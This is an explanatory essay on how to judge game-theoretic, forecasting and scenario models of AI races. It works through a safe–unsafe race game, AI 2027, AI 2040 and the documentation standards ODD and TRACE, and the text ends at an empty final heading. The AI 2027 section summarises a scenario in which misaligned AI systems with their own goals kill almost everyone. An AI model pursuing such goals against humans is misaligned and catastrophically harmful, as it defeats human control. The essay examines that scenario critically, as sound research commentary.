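# How to judge simulation models of strategic AI scenarios

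## What is a simulation model of AI competition?

A simulation model of AI competition is a simplified description of rivals developing advanced artificial intelligence, precise enough that someone can solve it, run it on a computer or play it as a game to see what happens. The rivals may be companies or states, mostly the large AI laboratories and the governments of the United States and China. Modellers usually want to know whether competition will push the rivals to neglect safety to finish first, and what might prevent that.

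*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), itself a race model, traces such models to economists' work on patent races from 1979 onwards, and then to a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues in which the value of arriving first weakens the incentive to be careful. The word "simulation" now covers algebra, computer programs, forecasts, and role-playing exercises in which people act as national leaders. Even within science, no single definition of computer simulation is appropriate, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science*. All these kinds of simulation require someone to decide who acts, what they can do and what happens next.

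### The safe–unsafe race game

The parts of such a model are easiest to see in a small example. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* describes a two-player race that Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) built for an experiment with paid volunteers. We will call it the "safe–unsafe race game".

The actors are two companies. In each round both choose between two actions, safe development and unsafe development, and neither sees the other's choice until both have made it. Safe development carries a company 1 step forward and unsafe development 1.5 steps. Each round also pays a little money, which depends on both choices:

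| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **You play safe** | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| **You play unsafe** | 2.4 | 2.0 |

These four payoffs follow from how the companies divide 4 units each round. Each company's share is proportional to its speed, and a safe company then loses 1 unit to its precautions. Two safe companies each get 2 and keep 1. A safe company facing an unsafe one gets 4 × 1/2.5 = 1.6 and keeps 0.6, while its rival gets the other 2.4.

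The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth, and after every later round, there is a 0.2 chance that it ends, which makes nine rounds the average. Neither company knows in advance which round will be the last. When the race stops, the company with more steps wins a prize of 100, or each takes 50 if they are level. Then comes the danger. The winner faces a setback with a probability of

setback risk = maximum risk × (unsafe rounds ÷ all rounds)

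and a setback wipes out its whole payoff, the round earnings as well as the prize. After a tie, each company faces its own draw. A company that finishes behind never faces one, however recklessly it played, and keeps what it earned along the way. Fernández Domingos and Han ran the game with the maximum risk set at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9.

The state of the model is the information needed to stop the game and resume it later: the round number and, for each company, its steps, its earnings, its count of unsafe rounds and, if the rival reacts to it, its last move. The rules of change determine the next state from the current state and the two companies' choices. Parameters are the numbers that the modeller sets, such as the prize of 100 or the 0.2 chance of ending. The model's structure is what remains when those numbers are removed, such as having two companies rather than five, two speeds, and a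 setback that strikes only a winner. Functional form is the shape of an equation. Here the setback risk rises in a straight line with the share of unsafe rounds, but another modeller might have used a curve that stays low and then rises sharply. The outputs are what the modeller chooses to record at the end, such as who won, what each side earned or how often they played unsafe.

Here is one short race, with the maximum risk at 0.6.

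| Round | A plays | B plays | A earns | B earns | A's steps | B's steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unsafe | safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | unsafe | safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | unsafe | unsafe | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | safe | unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| 5 | safe | safe | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.5 | 6.0 |

If the race ends there, A wins by half a step and has 8.4 in earnings plus the prize of 100. It played unsafe in three of the five rounds, so its setback risk is 0.6 × 3/5 = 0.36. It keeps the 108.4 with probability 0.64 and otherwise gets nothing, so its average payoff is about 69.4. B gets 6.6 for certain.

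If A had played safe in round 3 and B had played the same moves, both would have finished on 6 steps with 7.0 in earnings, 50 from the prize and a setback risk of 0.24, for an average of about 43.3 each. A's third unsafe round therefore raised A's average by about 26 units and lowered B's by nearly 37. The round payoffs are small, so the result depends almost entirely on who is ahead at the end.

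The game is a simplification, and nobody presents it as a description of a real laboratory. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which had language models play the same game, calls it idealised but useful because an experimenter can change one feature and hold the rest fixed. The assumption that a setback harms only the player who suffers it is especially questionable, since many real safety failures would also hurt rivals and bystanders, as Fernández Domingos and Han themselves point out.

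### Equilibrium, prisoner's dilemma and assurance game

A strategy is a player's full plan of play, and an equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. An equilibrium can be terrible for everyone in it, and it may not be what real people would do.

The most famous terrible equilibrium is that of the prisoner's dilemma. In early 1950, two researchers, Flood and Dresher, had a pair of colleagues play a game with this structure a hundred times, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. The story about prison sentences came later. In the AI version, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is that both race, even though both would prefer mutual restraint. A promise to hold back would do little to prevent this, because each side would gain by breaking it even if it fully trusted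 the other.

In an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, each side does best to show restraint if its rival does and to race if its rival races. The game has two equilibria, mutual restraint and the worse outcome of mutual racing, and which one the sides reach depends on whether they trust each other.

A single round of the safe–unsafe race game is neither of these. A company earns more by playing unsafe whatever its rival does, but two unsafe companies also earn more than two safe ones (2 each against 1 each), so they would not be better off if both played safe. Game theorists call this a deadlock. If there is a dilemma, it has to come from the race as a whole.

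Take companies that must pick one action and stick to it throughout, and a race of average length. Two safe companies end up with 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 each. A safe company that faces an unsafe one loses the race and keeps 9 × 0.6 = 5.4. An unsafe company that beats a safe one collects 100 + 9 × 2.4 = 121.6, and two unsafe companies collect 50 + 9 × 2 = 68 each, but both of those sums shrink by the maximum risk. Putting four different risks into these formulas, which are Fernández Domingos and Han's, gives four different games:

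| Maximum risk | Both safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 59 | 5.4 | 109.4 | 61.2 | deadlock |
| 0.30 | 59 | 5.4 | 85.1 | 47.6 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.60 | 59 | 5.4 | 48.6 | 27.2 | assurance game |
| 0.95 | 59 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 3.4 | safe is always better |

The borders lie at about 0.13, 0.52 and 0.92. Nothing in the rules changed from row to row except one number.

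Published work disagrees about which game describes the AI race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes a prisoner's dilemma model to advocates of racing and argues against it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what human minds can.) *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) models the contest between states as a "trust dilemma", in which they would rather all hold back and will race only if they believe others will. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, gives an analysis close to the table above. In it, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of catastrophe is low and becomes a stag hunt (an assurance game) past some crossover point. The disagreement is therefore in large part about how likely disaster is and how bad it would be compared with losing. It affects what a treaty would need, because a treaty in a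 prisoner's dilemma has to be backed by punishment, while in an assurance game reliable inspection might be enough.

### The main kinds of model

The models differ most in who or what picks the moves.

In a solved game, the modeller assumes that every player responds as well as possible to the others and works out the equilibria mathematically. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can choose any development speed between zero and full at every moment, while safety research advances at a fixed rate below full speed. Once the leading firm's capability passes the safety level, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and a wider gap never makes it less likely. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the type the paper studies. In a middle range, racing and "pacing" are both equilibria, and when the danger is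 high, only pacing is an equilibrium. One proof covers every value of the parameters within the model's assumptions, but the model must stay simple enough to solve.

Evolutionary simulations replace perfect reasoners with imitators. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) built the model on which the safe–unsafe race game is based, using a population of 100 virtual players who race in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more. In Fernández Domingos and Han's version, a player earning f₁ adopts the strategy of one earning f₂ with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(f₂ − f₁))). At β = 0 the probability is 1/2 whatever the players earn, and as β grows players almost always copy the better earner. Han and colleagues found that when the race is short and unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast, safe play is better for the group once the setback risk exceeds 0.33, but unsafe play still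 prevails until the risk reaches about 0.78. These simulations are a type of agent-based model, in which many individuals follow rules and their interaction produces the overall pattern. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023), the agents may represent people, institutions or microorganisms.

Forecasting models often have no players. They estimate how fast the technology will advance, and they handle uncertainty with Monte Carlo simulation, which means running the model many times with randomly drawn parameters to get a spread of results. One example is *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The model gives each uncertain quantity a triangular distribution, defined by its lowest, highest and most likely values. The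 program draws from these distributions and calculates how much of AI research AI performs each year. METR plotted 40 such runs, and most of them reached 99% automation by the early to middle 2030s. Such models are relevant to the study of competition because the speed of AI progress sets the competitors' timeline.

People can also make the moves. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise, participants play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft or Baidu. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. The game has two stated aims, to explore plausible futures and to make players aware of catastrophic risk, which may call for different designs. Any game of this sort also needs a way to decide what happens after the players move, called adjudication.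 The safe–unsafe race game uses a formula. In other games, a human umpire or a language model may decide, and the umpire's opinions then become part of the simulation model.

More recently, researchers have used language models, the systems behind chatbots, as the players. Pham and colleagues did this with the safe–unsafe race game, leaving all the arithmetic of progress and payoffs to a separate program. Part of the appeal is the low cost. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which sets language models against each other in invented nuclear crises, argues that they can play thousands of games and so produce data that would otherwise take decades of history or very expensive experiments. Running more games does not settle whether the results apply to anything other than language models.

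The last type is the written scenario with a model behind it. An author chooses the moves, and calculations limit those choices to some extent. The best known is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), which draws on trend extrapolation and wargames. Its successor, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, comes with supplements on computing power and economic growth.

These kinds overlap. The same small race game, with identical payoffs, has served as an evolutionary simulation, an experiment on people and a test of language models.

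### Why these models are hard to judge

An engineer can check a simulation of a bridge by building the bridge, but most models of AI competition centre on an event that has not happened, the arrival of AI that gives its owner a decisive lead. Han and colleagues say they built their model because accessible data on the AI race is lacking. For the same reason, their readers can't check the model in the obvious way, by comparing its results with data.

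Fernández Domingos and Han could observe 173 races and count the outcomes, but a real AI race will happen only once. If a forecaster gave an outcome a 30% chance, the forecast is consistent with that outcome either occurring or not. A single result can be strong evidence against a model that ruled it out, but it is little evidence for or against a model that spread probability across several outcomes.

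A further difficulty, which weather forecasters do not have, is that the actors may read the model and respond to it. Officials in Washington debated *AI 2027* and insiders at the AI laboratories criticised it in detail, according to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026). US Vice President JD Vance appeared to refer to it in an interview, as reported in Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which draws on The Guardian. A warning that frightens people into caution will look wrong because it helped prevent what it predicted. A model can also help bring about what it predicts. In an assurance game, each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so a persuasive model of an inevitable race could help cause one.

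None of this makes the models useless, but it does mean that a reader has to examine them by other means than waiting. The useful questions are ones that anybody can try on the safe–unsafe race game:

- Did its makers mean it as a prediction, as an exploration of what would follow from certain assumptions, or as a story?
- What did they assume, both in the rules they wrote down, such as the one that spares a losing company any setback, and in what they left unsaid?
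- Where did the numbers come from, and would the result survive a prize of 20 instead of 100?
- Would it survive a different structure, say five companies, or a setback that strikes everyone?
- Has anyone outside the team rebuilt it or checked it against evidence, and what did they find?
- If people or language models played it, what did their play reveal about the world, and what only about the players?
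- Could a careful writer have reached the same conclusion in a page of prose?

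## Is the model predicting, exploring or telling a story?

Judging a model requires knowing what it is for. The table of four risk levels in the safe–unsafe race game would be useless to an investor who wants to predict which laboratory will be ahead in 2028. It is quite good at correcting someone who believes that every race is a prisoner's dilemma, because that takes only a counterexample.

Researchers in social simulation, the field that models societies on computers, distinguish seven purposes, each with its own ways of failing:

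| Purpose | What the modeller tries to do | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Anticipate facts the modeller does not yet know, reliably and accurately enough to be useful | New data contradict the model, or nobody can say when to rely on it |
| Explanation | Trace a possible chain of causes behind something already observed | The match needs very special settings, or depends on mechanisms that do not exist |
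| Description | Record what matters about one particular case | Important features are missing, or the link to evidence is unclear |
| Theoretical exposition | Find out how a set of mechanisms behaves in general | The code has an error, or the result vanishes when conditions change slightly |
| Illustration | Make an idea clear with an example | The example is muddled, or readers take it for evidence |
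| Analogy | Offer a new way of thinking about something | People treat the comparison as an explanation |
| Social learning | Help a group build a shared understanding | The organisers or the strongest participants impose their own view |

Prediction, explanation and description all require a comparison with evidence. Since the event at the centre of the AI race has yet to happen, no model can describe or explain it, and any claim to predict it lacks a track record. Most models of AI competition therefore belong in the lower four rows, but they can still be useful. Thomas Schelling's model of housing showed that neighbourhoods can separate sharply even if each resident wants only 30% of the neighbours to be of their own kind. This refuted the assumption that strong prejudice was the only possible cause of segregation, although it did not establish what had caused segregation in Chicago.

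A modeller can reuse the same code for a new purpose, but has to justify the model again for that purpose. The 173 races that Fernández Domingos and Han observed are evidence about how paid volunteers behave in the safe–unsafe race game. Anyone who wants to use the game to explain how AI laboratories behave needs evidence about those laboratories.

Problems usually start when a model's purpose shifts without anyone saying so. In 1972 a group working for the Club of Rome published a computer model in which delayed feedback between industry, population and resources could end in collapse. The group wrote that its curves were not exact predictions, but that the model was already good enough to be of some use to decision-makers. It did not make clear what that use was. Many readers took the curves as predictions, and critics attacked them as such.

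### Consolidating and exploring

In *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (1992), written at the RAND Corporation for the US Army, Bankes blamed most of the trouble with policy models on confusing prediction with exploration. *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1993) describes the two uses. A consolidative modeller gathers what people know about a system into one model and uses it to predict what the system will do. An exploratory modeller runs computational experiments to help people reason about a system that is too uncertain to predict.

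Consolidation works where engineers can test the model against the real system. Bankes invented a story to show what happens where they can't. Generals order a combat simulation containing every factor that might matter. It grows to several million lines of code and needs hundreds of thousands of inputs, so its operators can run only a few cases. The graphics are excellent and the sponsors find the results compelling, but the detail that makes the simulation look realistic also makes it nearly impossible to question. Then people notice unrealistic outputs, each revision makes the program harder to understand, and the generals eventually abandon it and start on its successor.

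In exploratory work, a run is an experiment on the model and directly shows only what follows from one set of assumptions. For Bankes, the result of a study is the argument someone builds from many runs, and the output of any single run has no particular meaning for policy.

The safe–unsafe race game supports a small argument of this kind. In a race of average length, both companies do better if they both play safe than if they both race, once the maximum risk exceeds about 0.13, the first of the borders worked out earlier. Someone who is sure that the maximum risk is at least 0.2, but has no idea whether it is 0.3 or 0.9, can still conclude that both companies in the game would gain from mutual restraint. A consolidative modeller would have picked a best guess, perhaps 0.3, and concluded that the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

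Bankes argues that nobody can safely draw a conclusion from an unvalidated model without examining alternatives to it. A modeller who runs one set of assumptions and reports the answer has neither explored nor predicted, even if they call the exercise exploratory.

### Artistic licence

A written scenario needs details that no evidence can supply. Inventing them to make the story complete is called artistic licence. It is legitimate if the author marks the details as invented and bases no conclusions on them.

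Suppose a writer retells the five-round race from the previous section, in which company A won by half a step. The writer names the companies and gives A a nervous chief executive who panics when B speeds up in round 3. The writer also has to decide whether A suffers its setback, which had a probability of 0.36, and chooses that it doesn't. These additions are harmless unless the writer concludes from them that panic makes companies cut corners. The model includes moves and payoffs but not panic, so the only support for that conclusion is a detail the writer invented.

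A reader can use three checks to tell whether a detail is a forecast or artistic licence. The first is whether it comes with a probability. An author who gives an event a 15% chance has told readers how much weight to put on it. The second is whether it has a date. A claim that something will happen by the end of 2027 can turn out to be wrong, so an author who makes it has a forecaster's responsibilities. The third and most important check is whether the conclusion still holds when the detail is changed. If it doesn't, the author has to defend the detail as a factual claim, however it is labelled.

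### The status of *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, AI systems come close to fully automating programming in early 2027 and are superintelligent, far better than the best humans at every mental task, by the end of the year. During that year, a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to keep racing China or slow down, and the story has an ending for each choice. In the racing ending, AI systems with goals of their own kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, a delay of a few months is enough to make the American systems safe.

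Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the story, said in *50*, an August 2026 episode of the podcast AXRP, that the team wanted it to be as plausible as possible given how detailed it was. The team tried to write what it thought most likely on the biggest matters, such as the timing, whether the AI's goals would go wrong and how far governments would get involved. It was less confident in the smaller details. For example, the story specifies what the AI systems want, and Lifland recalled giving that particular answer a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%.

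Lifland also gave a good reason not to choose the most likely event at every step. If there is a 3% chance each month that something very strange happens, a writer who always picks the most likely course will leave it out every month. But the chance of at least one such event over three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67%, so the writer's history will be improbably calm. Lifland thought *AI 2027* probably had too few wild events.

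By the test above, the year is a forecast, because it is a date, it is in the title, and everyone on the team considered 2027 one of the most likely years or close to it. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median, the date he thought as likely to be too early as too late, had slipped to 2028 by publication. The AI's exact goals are storytelling licence, and a reader should hope to find a probability attached to them.

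The deaths are harder to classify. Lifland put the chance that misaligned AI would kill all humans at less than 50%, and recalled that many of the authors put it close to 50% when they wrote. The conclusion that humans could lose control of AI doesn't depend on the deaths, because Lifland places the point of no return in late 2027, more than two years before the attack. But a reader who concludes that AI will kill everyone in 2030 is relying entirely on an ending about which the authors were much less confident.

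The happier ending is also less of a forecast than it looks. Lifland said the team tried for a while to write an ending in which making AI safe takes more than a few months and humanity still succeeds, but they could not make the politics realistic, so they settled for one in which a few months are enough. They also worried that publishing only one ending would make them look more certain than they were.

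Readers did not always follow these distinctions. According to Lifland, many fixated on the year 2027, and some were annoyed that it was not the team's median estimate. A review in *Inference Magazine* recommended reading Kokotajlo and colleagues both as a step-by-step forecast and as speculative fiction. The blog post *Introducing Plan A* (2026) credits the scenario with predicting the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026. It is fair to credit a forecast with its successes, as long as its failures are counted too. The calculations published alongside the story need to be examined separately. Lifland said the timing calculations came too late to change the story much and served mainly to explain the team's reasoning.

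### *AI 2040* and the absurd premise

The AI Futures Project labelled the sequel, *AI 2040*, more carefully. It calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction", although it considers the plan plausible enough to aim for. Kokotajlo described it the same way in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published for the 80,000 Hours podcast. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to hold back, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

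Nobody should score 2040 as a forecast, then. The 2030 date is different, because it is meant as what would have happened without a deal, and much of the recommendation's urgency comes from it. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the world is "currently on track" for a frightening status quo, and that the plan would stretch a one-year change over perhaps a decade. A recommendation like this also assumes that the deal would hold and that the extra years would make people safer. Both are claims about the world that may be false, so they need checking even though they appear in a hopeful story.

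James Pethokoukis, who writes about economic growth and technology, wants to reject much more. In *Superintelligence soon*, Pethokoukis (2026) adapts the legal maxim that a jury may disregard all the testimony of a witness who lied about one important fact. He proposes that if a key premise of a scenario is plainly absurd, readers can reasonably treat the whole scenario as absurd. He takes roughly this view of *AI 2040*, and finds its economic argument weak even if one accepts its technology.

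The maxim makes sense in court because a jury often has no way to check a witness's other statements. A reader of a scenario can usually work out which conclusions depend on which premise. If the scenario's economics are absurd, its account of work and wages is unreliable too, but whether two governments could verify a limit on AI development is a separate question. Pethokoukis has a stronger case when the absurd premise is a key one. If it were absurd to expect superintelligence around 2030, most of the urgency would disappear.

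Lifland had already answered a related complaint about the earlier scenario. He accepted that a wild detail gives critics "ammo", but argued that whatever actually happens will be full of unlikely details, so a detailed story without any would be unrealistic. This is a good defence of unlikely details, but it doesn't justify an absurd premise that the conclusion depends on.

Writing several scenarios makes it hard to mistake any one of them for a forecast. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built five scenarios by varying whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor dominates or several compete. Each scenario has two endings, which makes ten in total. But the think tank also commits itself to less this way, so critics have less to argue with.

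### Illustrative numbers to two decimal places

Equations leave room for invention too, and there it is easier to overlook. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a paper from September, models AI that speeds up the research that produces better AI. Its central quantity resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic:

R = (share of the gain that gets through × research gain) ÷ rate of hardening

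The research gain is how much more productive research becomes when AI gets better at it. The share is the part of that gain left after losses in testing and deployment. Hardening is how quickly further progress becomes more difficult. The effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next when R is above 1 and fades when R is below 1.

Burtsev then compares three ways of organising research. The first AGI appears after 10.40 years with closed laboratories, 9.75 years with an open research community and 8.97 years with competition between global blocs. Burtsev reports these times to a hundredth of a year, which is less than four days, but also writes that "all strategic parameters are illustrative" and that the times are conditional outputs and not forecasts.

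It is worth seeing where such years come from. Capability in the model runs from 0, today, to 1, the limit of the current approach to research. Burtsev places AGI at 0.50 and superintelligence at 0.80, and calls both values illustrative. To set the clock, he takes a date of 2050 for AGI, broadly in line with expert surveys, which makes 24 years from 2026 if AI does not speed up research at all. On that baseline,

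years to reach capability x = 24 × x ÷ (1 − x)

so superintelligence takes 96 years. Had Burtsev placed it at 0.75, it would take 72. No measurement favours one value over the other, so 24 years of the answer hang on a choice that could easily have gone the other way.

The ranking of the three worlds is not much more reliable. Burtsev gave global competition 20% more research effort than the reference case and the open community 20% less. Concluding from the results that geopolitical rivalry brings AGI sooner would therefore, at least partly, restate those assumptions.

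A group of laboratories can be self-amplifying even if none of its members is, and this result does not depend on these numbers. Suppose each of two laboratories turns one unit of improvement into 0.8 of a unit of its own in the next cycle, and 0.3 of a unit also leaks to its rival. Each laboratory's gains would die away in isolation, but with the leaks, one unit in each becomes 1.1 in each, then 1.21, and so on. Burtsev proves the result in general for the case without delays, which is a legitimate use of the model as theoretical exposition. The decimals are also harmless for someone rerunning the published code, since a mismatch would reveal a mistake, but they become misleading when someone quotes them as dates.

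### Chameleon models

Paul Pfleiderer, a finance professor at Stanford, calls models that people use in this slippery way chameleons. *Camaleones* (Pfleiderer 2014), the Spanish version of his essay, starts from what he calls bookshelf models. A bookshelf model is an argument that certain conclusions follow from certain assumptions, and it can be worth having even if the assumptions are false. Before applying one to the world, people should pass it through a filter by asking whether its assumptions fit what they already know and whether it leaves out something important.

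A chameleon is a model that is not put through the filter. Its supporters present it as relevant to policy, but when somebody questions its assumptions, they say that it is only a model. Pfleiderer describes how this can happen without dishonesty. A researcher shows that X follows from a set of assumptions, and others cite the work as having shown X, without mentioning the assumptions. If a sceptic brings them up, the supporters reply that all models are unrealistic, or that X deserves to be taken seriously until data refute it.

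Pfleiderer objects to that last reply because a skilled theorist can choose assumptions that yield almost any result. He calls this theoretical cherry-picking. The existence of a model with conclusion X is therefore very weak evidence for X.

Hatcher and Minford (2023), in *Chameleon models in economics*, argue that people should test such models rigorously against data rather than reject them in advance for failing a reality filter. They have a point in economics, where data are plentiful and a strange assumption sometimes does little harm. But the decisive data do not exist for a race to superintelligence, so for now we have to rely mostly on the filter. The filter is only as good as the knowledge of the person applying it, and knowledge about AI is in dispute, so Pethokoukis and Kokotajlo would filter out very different models.

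### Four worlds and a newspaper column

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race or to pause. Most of the team is at KU Leuven in Belgium, and two members are at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence. In the model, winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe, in which both sides lose C. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, and an uncertainty setting determines how easily a state can overcome its rival's lead.

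The combinations of best replies give four "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, each state will pause if it expects the other to, as in an assurance game. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up.

The formulas in the appendix give numerical values for the borders. The values here assume that W = 1, so the winner gets everything, and use the lower of the two uncertainty settings that Roussel and colleagues plot. If the states are level, they are in Preemption when C is below about 1.6, in Trust from there up to about 8.9, and in Safe Harmony above that. If one state has a lead of 0.2, enough to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, Subversion covers values of C from about 1.4 to 3.6.

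Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence say that stopping is against each state's interest. Roussel and colleagues reply that this is not necessarily so, and their model is enough to show it, because a single consistent counterexample will do. But in their abstract they go further and claim that growing concern about AI makes a stable moratorium "increasingly plausible in the current geopolitical landscape". Their evidence is open letters, opinion polls, summits and new government institutes. None of it measures C in units of the value of winning, so it cannot show whether governments are nearer to 1 or to 9. Some of the concern may be about the likelihood of catastrophe, which the model fixes at 15%, rather than about C.

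The formulas also give the word "moratorium" a different meaning. When both states pause, one of them still wins and collects the full prize, now without any risk. This is closer to a slow and perfectly safe race than to the prohibition that the Future of Life Institute has called for, and it is easier to accept. Roussel and colleagues do list many of their simplifications, including a single round, two players and shared beliefs about how bad a disaster would be.

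People who cite a model usually leave out such caveats. In a column for The New Indian Express, Aditya Sinha used the four worlds to judge an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei had called for outside evaluators inside AI laboratories, coordination among laboratories in democracies, an attempt at agreement with China and tighter controls on chips. Sinha called the essay "a Subversion document" because it assumes that the laggard will not stop. He then credited the model with finding that Subversion would end if the laggard feared catastrophe more, but not if it ran short of chips.

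Roussel and colleagues report no such finding. They use the same C for both states and leave perceived costs that differ between players to future work. Sinha's claim is a reasonable inference from the formulas, and half of it is correct. With C at 2, doubling the leader's advantage from 0.2 to 0.4 does leave the two states in Subversion. But it also cuts the laggard's chance of winning from 38% to 8%, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 5.7% to 1.1%. So if chip controls widen the lead, the model supports Amodei's chip policy on this point, although Sinha used it to argue against that policy. The model does not cover whether real chip controls would widen the lead or make China race harder.

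Sinha also misdescribes the 15% as a survey median. Roussel and colleagues put the median forecast for human extinction at around 5%, and chose 15% as their own estimate for a broader class of disasters after looking at several surveys that asked different questions. Sinha is right that treating AI as a winner-takes-all contest shrinks the room for agreement in the model. He also makes the sharp objection that a bad enough catastrophe can justify any pause, and that the people who want the pause are the ones who estimate how bad the catastrophe would be. He does not apply this objection to the Leuven model, where C has no upper limit and the results depend on its size.

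## How can a reader find out what a model assumes?

Aditya Sinha's misreading of the four worlds was partly a mistake about assumptions. Roussel and colleagues disclose that both states have the same cost of catastrophe, but a columnist looking at a coloured map of four worlds has little reason to check. Other assumptions are harder to find. Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity auditing*, repeat the philosopher Elijah Millgram's remark that even a model's builders normally can't remember many of its assumptions.

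### Where the assumptions sit

Parameters are the easiest assumptions to find because each one needs an explicit value. Functional forms need more attention. For example, the risk formula in the safe–unsafe race game is linear, so in a race of a given length, each careless round adds the same amount of danger. If the danger stayed low until many careless rounds had accumulated, a company could cheat once or twice at almost no risk, and its rival would have less reason to trust a promise to play safe.

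A model's choice of actors determines who can be part of the solution. Fernández Domingos and Han model two companies and no government, so their game can't show what a regulator would achieve. The available actions limit the possible solutions further, since a company in the game can't inspect its rival, share safety research with it or leave the race.

A reader can easily overlook the rule that ends the game. The race ends by chance, no matter how far any company has got, so the game has no bearing on the common worry that racing makes AGI arrive sooner. If the race had a finish line at 9 steps instead, two safe companies would need nine rounds to reach it and two unsafe ones only six.

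The scoring is also an assumption. The prize for winning is 100, and a setback leaves the winner with nothing. That is only 5.4 less than the average score of a company that always plays safe and loses to an unsafe rival. Someone who takes a setback to mean human extinction would score it much lower, and unsafe play would then be the better choice at far fewer levels of risk.

Omissions are the hardest to spot because they aren't on the page. One method is to check whether each word in the conclusion has a counterpart in the model's rules. Roussel and colleagues, for example, use the word "moratorium" for what is, in their model's rules, a slow and safe race.

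### ODD and TRACE

Ecologists met this problem early, because they write agent-based models of animals and trees, and no short set of equations describes such a model. In 2006 a group of them proposed a standard format called ODD, for "Overview, Design concepts, Details". Its current version, which Grimm, Railsback and colleagues (2020) set out in *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models*, has seven elements. Each raises a question about the race game:

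| Element | What the modeller writes down | A question for the race game |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose and patterns | The question to answer, and the real patterns by which to judge the model | Which observed race should it resemble? |
| 2. Entities, state variables and scales | Who and what is in the model, what can vary, how long a step lasts | Is a round a week or a year? |
| 3. Process overview and scheduling | What happens, and in what order | Does either company see the other's move first? |
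| 4. Design concepts | Eleven topics, including which behaviour the modeller imposes and which emerges | Do players become reckless, or did someone program them to be? |
| 5. Initialization | The state of everything at the start | Do the companies start level? |
| 6. Input data | Outside data that the model uses as it runs | Does any news from the real world come in? |
| 7. Submodels | Every process in full detail | What is the formula for setback risk? |

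The first row is hard to fill in for a model of AI competition, because no AI race has finished and so there is none for the model to resemble. Grimm and colleagues accept general beliefs about how a system behaves in place of data, so a modeller could write that laboratories which fall behind take more risks, and readers could then dispute it. They are stricter about purpose, and consider it too vague to say that a model is meant to "explore" or "study" something, which often means that the modeller put some mechanisms together and watched what happened.

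They also warn that modellers tend to describe what they think the model does, and they advise describing what the program does instead.

ODD describes the finished model, while a second format, TRACE, documents how it was developed. *Keeping modelling notebooks with TRACE* (Ayllón, Railsback and colleagues, 2021) divides a TRACE document into eight parts. The first two are the problem and a description of the model, which can use the ODD format. The next three cover the quality of the data, the reasons for the simplifications, and the tests for programming errors. The sixth reports how well the output fits observations and how much tuning that took. The seventh describes how the model behaves when someone varies it, and the eighth compares it with data that weren't used to build it.

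Ayllón and colleagues want modellers to compile all this from a daily notebook, which they estimate takes about 15 minutes a day. Much of a model's design comes from "playing with" it, and without notes nobody can reconstruct why the modellers kept one version. Notes also help expose the theoretical cherry-picking that Pfleiderer warned about, because a reader who sees only the published equations can't tell whether they were the first attempt or the tenth. Roussel and colleagues do a small part of this work by justifying each variable. For instance, they defend having only two players on the grounds that few countries have the necessary computing power and talent. But they don't report which other versions they tried.

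Published code shows assumptions that the written description leaves out. It also shows when that description is wrong, as it did for the forecasting model behind *AI 2027*. If a simulation involves chance, the code should come with its random seed, the number from which the computer generates its "random" draws. Anyone who runs the same program with the same seed on the same software should get the same result, so a different result reveals a mistake. But a single run may not be typical. The safe–unsafe race might end after five rounds with one seed and after fifteen with another, so a careful reader will also change the seed and check whether the conclusion changes.

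### Sensitivity auditing

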